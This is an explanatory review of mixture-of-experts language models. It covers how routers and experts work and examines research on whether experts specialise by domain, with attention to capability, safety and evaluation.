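# Specialising mixture-of-experts models by domain: capability, safety and evaluation

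## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what specialising it could mean

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of input. The design is now standard in large language models because it lets developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without adding computation in the same proportion. The name suggests that each expert handles a different subject, such as medicine, law or code. If models worked that way, or could be trained to, a hospital or a software firm might run only the part it needs. Specialising a model by domain means bringing about some version of this, where a domain is a subject or kind of text, however its boundaries are drawn.

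### A transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts one token at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer updates it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward step then works on each position by itself: a small network expands the hidden state into a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result again. Both steps add their output to the hidden state and do not replace it. For the token at position $t$, leaving out some rescaling,

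$$u_t = h_t + \text{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_t), \qquad h'_t = u_t + \text{FFN}(u_t).$$

After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, each token goes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer, so a bigger network requires more computation for every token.

### The router and the experts

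A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention as it is and puts $N$ feed-forward networks, $E_1$ to $E_N$, where the single one used to be. A router, which is a small learned function, picks the ones that process each token. In the version that Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, set out, the router holds one learned vector $e_i$ for each expert. It multiplies the hidden state by each of these vectors and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive scores that sum to 1:

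$$s_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_t \cdot e_j)}.$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set $\mathcal{K}_t$, and computes only those. Their outputs, weighted by $g_i$, go into the hidden state:

$$h'_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_t} g_i\, E_i(u_t).$$

Some models use the scores directly as weights, so that $g_i = s_i$. Others first rescale the chosen scores to sum to 1. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts run, and their rescaled weights are 0.625 and 0.375. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that rescaling keeps the layer's output from shrinking just because the router spread its scores thinly over many experts and left the chosen few with small scores.

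The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer. Two tokens in one sentence can go to different experts, and so can the same word in different contexts. Each expert belongs to a single layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers of 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total. Each token uses 8 experts per layer, or 384 across all layers. A "medical expert" in such a model would have to be a collection of experts spread through its layers.

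Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together by predicting the next token. The name "expert" can be misleading, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that some experts handle tasks as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX.

### Shared experts and active parameters

Many designs add one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai and colleagues used them alongside smaller, more numerous experts to address two problems in earlier designs. With only 8 or 16 large experts, each had to learn unrelated kinds of knowledge, and several learned the same common material. A shared expert holds the common material in one place. Smaller experts allow finer combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 gives 120 possible combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 gives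 about 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation.

Researchers disagree about whether shared experts help. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 2,000 models of up to 6.6 billion parameters and found that an always-active shared expert left performance the same or made it worse. Alibaba dropped shared experts from its Qwen3 models, but Solar Open, a 2026 model, has one. Even a model without a shared expert has many shared parameters, which every token passes through. These make up attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer.

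For this reason the active parameters, those that the model uses for one token, make up a larger share of the total than the number of chosen experts would suggest. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts in each layer, or 6.25%. But according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) it has 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active ones, which is 10.8%. Jiguo Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives an approximation that accounts for the gap:

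$$P_{\text{active}} \approx P_{\text{shared}} + \frac{k}{N}\,P_{\text{experts}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{shared}}$ is the number of parameters that every token uses. Solving for the Qwen model gives roughly 29 billion parameters in the experts and 1.5 billion in the shared parts. Each token uses about 1.8 billion of the expert parameters and all of the shared ones, so the shared parts make up about a twentieth of the stored parameters but nearly half of those used for each token. The split is rough because developers count embeddings in different ways.

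Larger models show the same gap. Their figures below come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), except those for Kimi K2, which come from a survey by Jiguo Li, a secondary source.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts chosen per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 10.8% | 8 of 128 (6.25%) |
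| Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 11.7% | 8 of 128 (6.25%), plus 1 shared |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 8 of 128 (6.25%) |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 (2.1%) |

### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to use only a few experts. Early in training, some experts score slightly higher than others by chance. Only the experts that process a token learn from it, so the favoured ones improve faster and their scores rise further. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the router kept settling on the same few experts, and describes the imbalance as self-reinforcing. A model with 128 experts may then effectively use only a handful. The imbalance also slows computation, because developers spread the experts over many chips, and the other chips must wait for the one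 holding a popular expert to finish.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective with a small weight:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i.$$

In this formula $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all the token assignments in a batch of training text, and $P_i$ is the average score that the router gave it. With 128 experts and 8 chosen per token, the penalty is 1 when the load is perfectly even and 16 when every token goes to the same eight experts with equal scores. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts, which pushes tokens to spread across all the experts. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open research model, compares training with and without this penalty and finds better predictions with it. It also calls removing the penalty an important direction for research, because the penalty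 forces the model "to use all experts approximately equally".

Experts can specialise and still be used equally, depending on the text over which their use is measured. Suppose code makes up a quarter of the training text. In a layer with 128 experts, 32 could process only code and still carry an equal share of the load, measured over all the training text. Measured over a single computer program, the same arrangement is badly unbalanced, and the penalty breaks it up.

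Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, showed that common training software computed the load-balancing loss over a micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one group of chips handles at a time. These sequences often come from one domain, so the router had to spread even pure code across all experts. When Qiu and colleagues computed the loss over the global batch, which contains hundreds of sequences from many sources, the choice of experts differed between domains. Performance also improved. In a model with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48.1% to 54.3%. The Qwen3 models use the global-batch loss.

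Other methods adjust the router more directly. DeepSeek-V3 adds an adjustable positive or negative amount to each expert's score, and a simple rule raises or lowers that amount at every training step. Li and colleagues describe this method as working best with a weakened balancing loss. In their own experiments, most reasonable balancing settings gave nearly the same results, and the number and size of the experts mattered far more.

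### Where the design came from

The idea dates to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks with a gating network that selected which of them should handle each case. They wanted to reduce interference. When one network learns several different subtasks, training on one disturbs the weights that the others rely on, which slows learning. Separate networks avoid this because an error on one case changes only the network that handled it.

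Jacobs and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Mixtures of 4 or 8 experts needed around 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 or more for a single network of similar size, and reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. The experts divided the work in a recognisable way, with some learning to tell apart one pair of similar vowels and others the other pair. In every run, though, all but two or three of the experts ended up almost unused.

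In that system the experts and their gate were the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues made the mixture one component of a larger network, which selected experts separately at each position in the text and ran only those. Their networks, built before the transformer became dominant, had up to 137 billion parameters. In one series of language models that used roughly equal amounts of computation, the largest had 4,096 experts and used 4 at a time. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of comparable models without the extra experts.

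Later work explains why developers kept going in this direction. Li and colleagues held the number of active parameters fixed and found that performance kept improving as they added inactive ones, up to a total of 128 times the number of active expert parameters. The Qwen Team reports that its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as its dense models trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters. These gains in efficiency and overall quality don't require the experts to correspond to subjects.

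### Few experts per token, many per task

It is tempting to reason that a model which uses 6.25% of its experts on each token could answer questions in one domain with a small fraction of them. Some arithmetic shows why this does not follow. Take one layer with 128 experts, 8 chosen per token, and suppose for the moment that the choices for different tokens are independent and every expert is equally likely. The probability that a given expert stays unused over $n$ tokens is

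$$\left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{n} = 0.9375^{\,n}.$$

After 10 tokens, the chance that a given expert is still unused is about 52%, so the text has used about 61 of the 128 experts. After 50 tokens, the chance is 4%. After 100 tokens, a paragraph of moderate length, it is about 0.16%, and on average 0.2 experts remain unused.

In practice, the router's choices are correlated and uneven. Tokens in one text resemble one another, and the router may well pick some experts far more often than others for a text on tax law. This slows the spread of use across experts but does not necessarily stop it. An expert that the router picks for only 1% of a domain's tokens, less than a sixth of the average rate, has a 37% chance of staying unused over 100 tokens but only about a 0.004% chance over 1,000. How often the router picks an expert in a domain is also a poor guide to how much that expert matters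 there, because a rare token can decide whether an answer is right. According to *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), tokens within one input activate different experts in existing models, and most or all of the experts are used during a task.

A mixture-of-experts design therefore reduces the computation per token but not the memory required, because the model must keep every expert available for the next token. A firm that uses Qwen3-30B-A3B only for contracts must still store all 30.5 billion parameters.

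### Three arrangements that share a name

Talk of "specialised experts" can refer to three quite different arrangements.

Specialising could mean building a single model whose experts have domains. The whole model stays in memory, the router still chooses experts for every token, and all domains share the same attention and output layers. Unlike in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, text about biology goes mostly to one group of experts in each layer and program code to another. A user might not notice the difference, but a developer could see from the routing which part of the model was in use, and could perhaps switch a part off.

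An expert subset goes further by removing the other experts. Wang and colleagues build one by running a small sample of a domain's text through the full model and ranking the experts in each layer by their average router score. They keep the highest-ranked experts and the shared parameters, and run these as a smaller model. Keeping 32 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B would leave roughly 8.7 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters, by the estimate above. The subset would need much less memory but about the same computation, because the number of active parameters would stay at 3.3 billion. If a token's usual experts have been removed, the router sends it to the highest-scoring experts that remain.

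The remaining arrangement consists of several separate models, the specialists, with a dispatcher in front of them. Each specialist is a complete model with its own attention, embeddings and output layer, which developers have trained or adapted for one domain. It may be dense or itself a mixture of experts. The dispatcher, which can be a piece of software or another model, sends each incoming request to a specialist. It typically chooses once per request, whereas a router chooses for each token at each layer. A dispatcher's mistake therefore matters more, because it sends the whole request to the wrong model rather than affecting one token in one layer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder are specialists of this sort, though the Qwen Team mentions them as tools for writing synthetic training text for Qwen3, not as parts of a dispatched system.

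Evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to another. Experts could be clearly associated with particular domains even if each domain still needed many other experts. The single model would then count as specialised, but a subset of its experts would fail on its own. Separate specialists could do well even if no expert in any model matched a domain, because their training does not depend on routing. The alternative to all three arrangements is the generalist, one model meant to serve every domain.

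### The case for specialisation in five premises

Arguments for specialising models by domain combine hopes about cost, capability and safety. Taken apart, the case rests on five premises.

1. *Experts can be made to match domains.* Dai and colleagues define expert specialisation as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". This premise asks for something more definite: the focus has to follow subjects that people recognise and care about, such as medicine or chemistry. It concerns which experts the router uses for which text, and leaves open whether those experts would be enough without the others.

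2. *A domain can be served by its own experts with little loss.* This is the claim an expert subset depends on. Someone who needs only legal text could keep the legal experts and the shared parameters, delete everything else and get nearly the answers that the full model would have given. "Little loss" needs a measure, for instance the drop in accuracy on legal questions against the full model, and a statement of how many experts remain.

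3. *A set of specialists covers what a generalist does.* The family as a whole has to match the single model, including on requests that span several domains, such as a question about liability for a faulty medical device, and on requests that fit none. The premise applies both to subsets of one model and to models that developers train separately, and for the latter it does not require the first two. It does require a dispatcher that sends requests to the right place.

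4. *A specialist lacks dangerous abilities it does not need and keeps its safety training.* There are two claims here. The first is about knowledge: a model for contract law would have no detailed virology in it to misuse. Wang and colleagues raise a related possibility for their own model, in which developers would switch off experts for gambling or adult content in products for children and expose biomedical ones only under conditions. The second claim is about safety behaviour, which means recognising harmful requests and refusing them or answering them safely. A developer who cuts a model down or trains it further on one domain would have to find that behaviour intact afterwards.

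5. *Narrower models are easier to evaluate.* A model with fewer abilities would give testers fewer to check, and a developer could concentrate on the failures that matter in one field. Wang and colleagues add a hope about monitoring. If experts follow domains, the routing itself becomes a signal, and a mathematics answer that draws heavily on experts for creative writing would be a reason to look more closely.

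## Whether experts in ordinary models have domains

Ordinary training does not assign subjects to experts, but experts could still come to specialise by subject. A developer would then only have to find the medical experts, not create them. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report finding domain-specific experts in all ten models they tested. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing follows the geometry of a model's hidden states and often makes no sense to a human reader. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things.

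### Four tests of specialisation

The phrase "an expert for medicine" can mean at least four things, listed here roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. *Preference.* The router picks the expert more often for medical text than for other text.
2. *Content.* The expert's computation is about medicine. For example, its neurons respond to medical concepts, or its output makes medical words more probable.
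3. *Effect.* Removing, weakening or amplifying the expert changes how well the model handles medical text, and has much less effect on other text.
4. *Sufficiency.* The expert, or a group of such experts together with the shared parameters, handles medical text without the rest.

A hospital that wants to run only part of a model needs sufficiency, while a developer who wants to switch off one ability without changing the others needs effect. Preference is the easiest to measure, since it only takes running text through the model and counting how often each expert is used, and many published claims rest on it.

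An invented example shows how little preference can mean. Suppose that code makes up 10% of a body of text, and that the router picks a certain expert for 12% of code tokens and 3% of all others. A chart of these rates would show a code expert, four times as likely to process a code token as any other token. But out of 1,000 tokens, the expert processes 12 of the 100 code tokens and 27 of the 900 others. Code makes up only 31% of its work:

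$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.12}{0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.90 \times 0.03} \approx 0.31.$$

Code makes up only 31% of the tokens this expert processes. The router would have to send it 27% of all code tokens for that share to reach half. Deleting the expert to remove coding ability would disturb more ordinary text than code, and 88% of code tokens are not routed to it.

Both ways of counting are in use. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to an expert, and compares it with the share the expert would receive if all experts were used equally. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), a small experimental set-up with clearly separated domains, counts an expert as specialised if most of its tokens come from one domain. The invented code expert could count as specialised by the first measure but would not by the second. The *Testbed* also allows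 for tokens that appear in every domain, such as "the", because processing them is little evidence that an expert specialises in any particular domain.

### Which experts the router picks

Early reports on open models disagreed about whether experts prefer particular domains. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), the developers of Mixtral (2024) reported limited specialisation by domain, while those of OLMoE found clearer links between experts and both domains and vocabulary. Herbst and colleagues list the DeepSeekMoE report (2024) among those that found specialisation by domain. All of these reports may be right about their own models, because their designs differ. Mixtral has a few large experts and uses a quarter of them for each token, while OLMoE uses an eighth. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect another cause, which is that Mixtral's developers started its experts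 as copies of one trained feed-forward network.

Chaudhari and colleagues later examined DeepSeekMoE. Its router picks 6 of 64 experts in each layer for each token, so if it used them evenly, each would process about 9.4% of any domain's tokens. In each domain they tried, a few experts in a layer processed well above that share, while most showed little activity specific to the domain.

Researchers also disagree about whether the router responds to the token alone or also to its context. The developers of OpenMoE, another model from 2024, found that a given token went to the same experts whatever its context. If that held generally, experts could specialise in particular words but hardly in subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday context and in program code. The word went to largely the same experts both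 times in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training.

Their explanation starts from the router's multiplication of the hidden state by each expert's learned vector $e_i$. For two tokens with hidden states $u$ and $u'$, the scores before the softmax differ by

$$e_i \cdot u - e_i \cdot u' = e_i \cdot (u - u').$$

When the two hidden states nearly coincide, this difference is small for every expert, and the router makes nearly the same choice. Attention mixes context into the hidden state, which is how the same word can end up with different experts. The reverse does not hold, because two hidden states can differ in directions that the router's vectors ignore. Five models showed this pattern: similar hidden states always led to similar scores, and dissimilar ones led to either. (The paper's abstract calls similarity of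 hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. Its plots support only "sufficient".)

The same mechanism also tends to send broad kinds of text to different experts. In *The Myth*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages of mathematics. Pairs of passages from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source, and correspondingly less similar expert use. So even they accept that mathematics and general text tend to go to different experts.

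They also show how the load-balancing loss can work against such preferences. Suppose that every hidden state in a batch of training text consists of a part $\mu$ that all tokens share and a part particular to each token. If $\mu$ raises some experts' scores more than others', it does so for the whole batch, and the load becomes uneven. The penalty is lowest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score and so does not affect which experts are chosen. In a batch that holds only code, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the text as code, so the router learns to ignore it. This fits the finding by Qiu and colleagues that experts lose their domains when developers balance the load over small batches. The proof covers a simplified penalty, but gpt-oss-20b showed the predicted suppression in its deeper layers. Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without a penalty, did not.

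Finer patterns are hard to interpret. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models, and listed the experts that did 80% of the work on each solution. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of the experts on their combined lists, and two solutions by the same model to different problems shared about as many. The choice of experts therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. This makes it less likely that there is an expert for combinatorics, but it is no evidence against experts for mathematics, since every text in the comparison was mathematical.

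Routing also changes once a model starts generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from a very hard academic exam and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon went to almost the same experts. Their routing became less similar as the model generated its answer to the question. The initial similarity may be specific to some models, as it was absent from ERNIE-4.5, which was not trained to reason at length. But researchers who record routing only for questions can misjudge which experts a model uses to answer them.

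### Languages

Routers can strongly prefer certain experts for a given language, but these preferences need careful interpretation. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* ran 1,300 parallel passages in Hebrew and English through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model of similar size. In their last layers, both models sent Hebrew tokens mostly to a small group of experts and spread English tokens more evenly. Japanese showed much the same pattern as Hebrew.

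The researchers thought Hebrew tokens were concentrated in a few experts because the training text contained too little Hebrew. When they continued training on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, Hebrew tokens spread over more experts, the two languages shared more of them, and benchmark scores improved. They describe the link between routing and scores as an association, and the extra Hebrew text would have helped in any case. Still, the models were worse at Hebrew when their Hebrew experts were more exclusive, so ranking the versions by how distinctly they routed Hebrew would have put them in the wrong order.

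### What experts compute

An expert could receive text from many domains and still perform one recognisable function on it, or receive text from one domain and do nothing specific to that domain. Researchers therefore have to examine its internal computations to find out what it does.

Herbst and colleagues began with neurons, the individual values in a feed-forward network's hidden layer. They trained sparse probes, simple classifiers limited to a few neurons, to detect 58 concepts in 12 models. The concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, program code and ordinary text. A single neuron was often enough to detect a concept in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models more often needed a combination. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture-of-experts models, because the researchers kept the best result for each concept from any expert in any layer, which in a large model means thousands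 of candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

They then described whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 text passages on which the expert's weighted output was largest and had another language model propose a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to sort new passages by whether the expert was active. In three models, this sorting had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, for most experts in the layers they labelled.

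The labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and an ERNIE expert continues phrases after "and" or "or". Some experts are also narrow in subject. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and another OLMoE expert responds to the rules of role-playing games. A few are close to what most people would call domain experts, such as the OLMoE expert that processes patents and legal documents and promotes words like "inventor". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly specialise in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad fields such as biology or merely in particular tokens.

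To support this, they sorted the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 groups of related words and calculated how far the words each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In late layers the departure was largest with 5,000 groups, which they take as a sign of narrow tasks. This is weaker evidence than the labels, because splitting categories into finer ones can raise a measure of this kind or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. An expert for all of biology would therefore also tend to score highest with 5,000 groups.

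Even the labels may make experts look more neatly specialised than they are, because they come from the passages where an expert is most active. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried to explain an expert's routing in general. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into many "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. For every expert, they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the features from all the experts by meaning into about 50 clusters.

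An expert with a single domain should have all 20 features in one cluster. Features drawn at random would occupy

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The measured averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in one deep layer. Experts are thus more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. Lasy and colleagues describe them as serving bundles of unrelated "micro-domains".

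They argue that training might favour such bundles because an expert can hold procedures for two unrelated kinds of text with little interference, as the two rarely occur together. Related procedures would often be needed at the same moment and would interfere with each other. The argument is plausible but untested here, and the single-cluster standard is demanding. Features for court names, case citations and contract clauses might fall into three clusters, but a law firm would still consider an expert that served all three a legal expert.

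### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that the expert is the wrong unit of analysis. In six models, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the hidden state, including the router's weight for its expert. They listed the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of five domains: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

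Lists from two samples of the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons. Lists from different domains shared 15% to 24%, and random lists would share about 6%. Some of the overlap within a domain could arise because both samples use the same experts, so the researchers also drew random lists with the same number of neurons from each expert. The real lists still overlapped by 22 to 40 percentage points more than these random lists. Domains therefore have characteristic neurons within experts as well as characteristic experts.

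These neurons are spread unevenly across experts that also serve other domains. Zhou and colleagues looked at the neurons listed for only one domain. Experts with an unusually large share of such neurons for a given domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts but held 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons. The router also sent them more of that domain's text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement, because researchers who compare domains will find experts that favour one of them, while those who examine any single expert will find that it serves several.

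The lists of important neurons depend on format as well as subject. When the researchers compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended text on the same kind of content, the lists shared only 35% of their neurons, against more than 60% within one format. Some apparent medical neurons may therefore be neurons for medical examination questions. The lists are also based on the size of each neuron's contribution, not on the effect of removing it, but Zhou and colleagues report that removing a domain's top neurons shows that the model relies on them.

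### Amplifying experts

Herbst and colleagues partly checked whether their labels describe what experts do to the output. They wrote sentences that should trigger a given expert and calculated how much each expert in the layer raised the score of the expected next word. In most cases the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unused 80% of the time. The test measured contributions with every expert in place, and other experts might supply the same word if the labelled one were removed.

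Do and colleagues intervened. They ranked experts by the score

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(S \mid e) - P(C \mid e)\bigr],$$

where $P(e \mid D)$ is how often the router picks expert $e$ in domain $D$, and the bracket is the share of the expert's tokens that are "domain-specific" minus the share that are "common". They then multiplied the routing weight of the single top-ranked expert by 3 and tested ten models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%.

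It does not follow that these are domain experts. A token counts as domain-specific if the model's prediction error depends strongly on it, and the score does not compare mathematics with any other subject. An expert that handles the important tokens in every field would therefore rank at the top for every field. Such experts may be common, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite several studies that found a small group of experts receiving most of the routing in all domains.

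Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that amplifies a randomly chosen expert by the same factor. Any disturbance of the routing might help a model that was performing below its best, and the paper's further tests suggest this. On biology questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 76.4% unmodified and 78.7% when the researchers amplified 20 chosen experts fivefold. When they cut the weights of those experts to a tenth, the model scored 77.0%, slightly above its unmodified score. Amplifying only the five highest-ranked experts gave 73.6%, below the unmodified score. If the ranking had found biology experts, weakening them should have lowered the score and amplifying the top five should have raised it.

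A large gain in chemistry raises the same doubt. On MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions, gpt-oss-120b rose from 50.2% to 79.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 79.8%, and RICE, a method that amplifies experts associated with reasoning in general, brought it to 78.0%. Since three such different interventions produced nearly the same score, the unmodified model was most likely losing marks for some reason unrelated to chemistry, perhaps the form of its answers. Some other gains are tiny in absolute terms. Two Qwen3 models each improved by 5.3 points on the biology part of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which amounts to one more correct answer out of 19.

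### Removing experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that routing statistics did not reliably predict which experts matter in OLMoE and two other models, which suggests that counting is not a good substitute for intervention. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the experts in use by a statistic, such as how often the router picks each one overall or how large its outputs are. They removed the top-ranked expert, measured the change in the model's prediction error, and did the same with the bottom-ranked one. The top-ranked expert was not reliably more important in any of the 60 combinations tested, which covered four statistics and five layers in each model.

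One reason is that experts can be redundant. In each layer tested among OLMoE's first ten, removing seven of a token's eight experts in that layer alone raised prediction error by less than 0.083 nats (the unit of error) on average, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity of less than about 9%. In the last layer, the same removal raised error by 0.431 nats, or perplexity by about 54%. These are averages over general text, so they don't establish whether an expert that prefers code matters for code, but they do show that an expert's effect on a domain needs separate evidence from its preference for that domain.

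Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, most directly test the effect of removing experts. They studied Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They chose six groups of 16 experts by routing preference and wrote down what each group should be for before removing any. Then they blocked one group at a time, so that the router had to use other experts, and measured the rise in prediction error on every kind of text. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt its own domain more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the worst damage to any comparable domain was at most a third of the damage to its own.

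The results, in nats, come from a set of texts that Salomone and colleagues had not used to choose the groups:

| Group removed | Rise in error, own domain | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise in a comparable domain | Passes with statistical uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
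| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | No |

Five of the six groups of experts mattered more to their own domain than random experts did. Preference was therefore a fair guide to where a domain's experts are, though the audit by Engmann and colleagues might suggest otherwise, but a poor guide to whether those experts serve only that domain. Removing the Arabic group raised the model's perplexity on Arabic sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, and did limited damage elsewhere. The other groups either clearly failed this test of exclusivity or had results that depended on the method of measurement. Spanish, for example, looked like a module on one collection of texts but not on another. Ignoring statistical uncertainty, Spanish and mathematics also pass, Spanish by 0.002 nats, and code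 fails by only 0.009 nats.

The mathematics experts seemed fairly separate from general reasoning when the researchers measured how well the model predicted correct answers it was given. But when the model had to work out the answers itself, removing those experts lowered its score by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on general questions. The samples were small, and the 16-point drop represents four of 25 mathematics problems. Removing the code experts made the model worse at predicting code but did not change its score on 60 programming tasks.

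Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are visible in every token, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share much of their computation. That would explain why the evidence looks better for languages than for subjects. It is also a reason not to rely on evidence about languages when a firm wants a model for a subject such as contract law.

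The design may also understate how modular the model is. Each group seems to have consisted of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next. Choosing groups separately for each layer might separate them more cleanly. The researchers checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where others had reported separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same separation. However, the check they report measured overlap in routing, so it does not show that the removal test would have detected a module there. They also did not test a group for safety behaviour, although other researchers have identified experts that refusal depends on.

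### Whether a domain's experts suffice

In *MoE Lens*, subtitled "An Expert Is All You Need", Chaudhari and colleagues compared the hidden state after adding the output of a token's highest-weighted expert with the hidden state after adding the outputs of all six of its experts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, reached 0.95 in some layers. But the similarity can be high even when the two additions have nothing in common, because both vectors contain the same hidden state from before the experts ran. For example, if that state has length 10 and the additions each have length 2 and are at right angles to it and to each other, the similarity is $100/104$, or 0.96.

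Their other measurement is more informative. When they ran the model with one expert per token instead of six, perplexity rose by only about 5%. This suggests that a token's best expert is often enough for that token, but not that one expert is enough for a whole domain, because the best expert changes from token to token.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick came closer to testing a fixed set of experts. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model had used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four unrelated topics, but it rose substantially on the model's answers. A developer who tested such a cut-down model only on documents would have thought it worked well. The same 12 experts were kept for every topic, so specialisation does not explain the small rise on prompts. Subsets of experts chosen by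 domain from standard models perform badly when run alone, which is why some developers train experts to follow domains from the start.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Several of these disputes would disappear if researchers agreed on terms. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call expert specialisation a myth, while the OLMoE report describes experts as specialised, yet both found that different kinds of text go to different experts. For specialisation, Wang and colleagues also require that a person be able to interpret the pattern for individual problems. Herbst and colleagues say that experts are not broad domain specialists, but describe one that works on patents and law. Whether this contradicts their conclusion depends on how broad a domain has to be, which is open to reasonable disagreement. The neuron-level results do not refute the expert-level ones, since a domain can have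 its own neurons without having its own experts.

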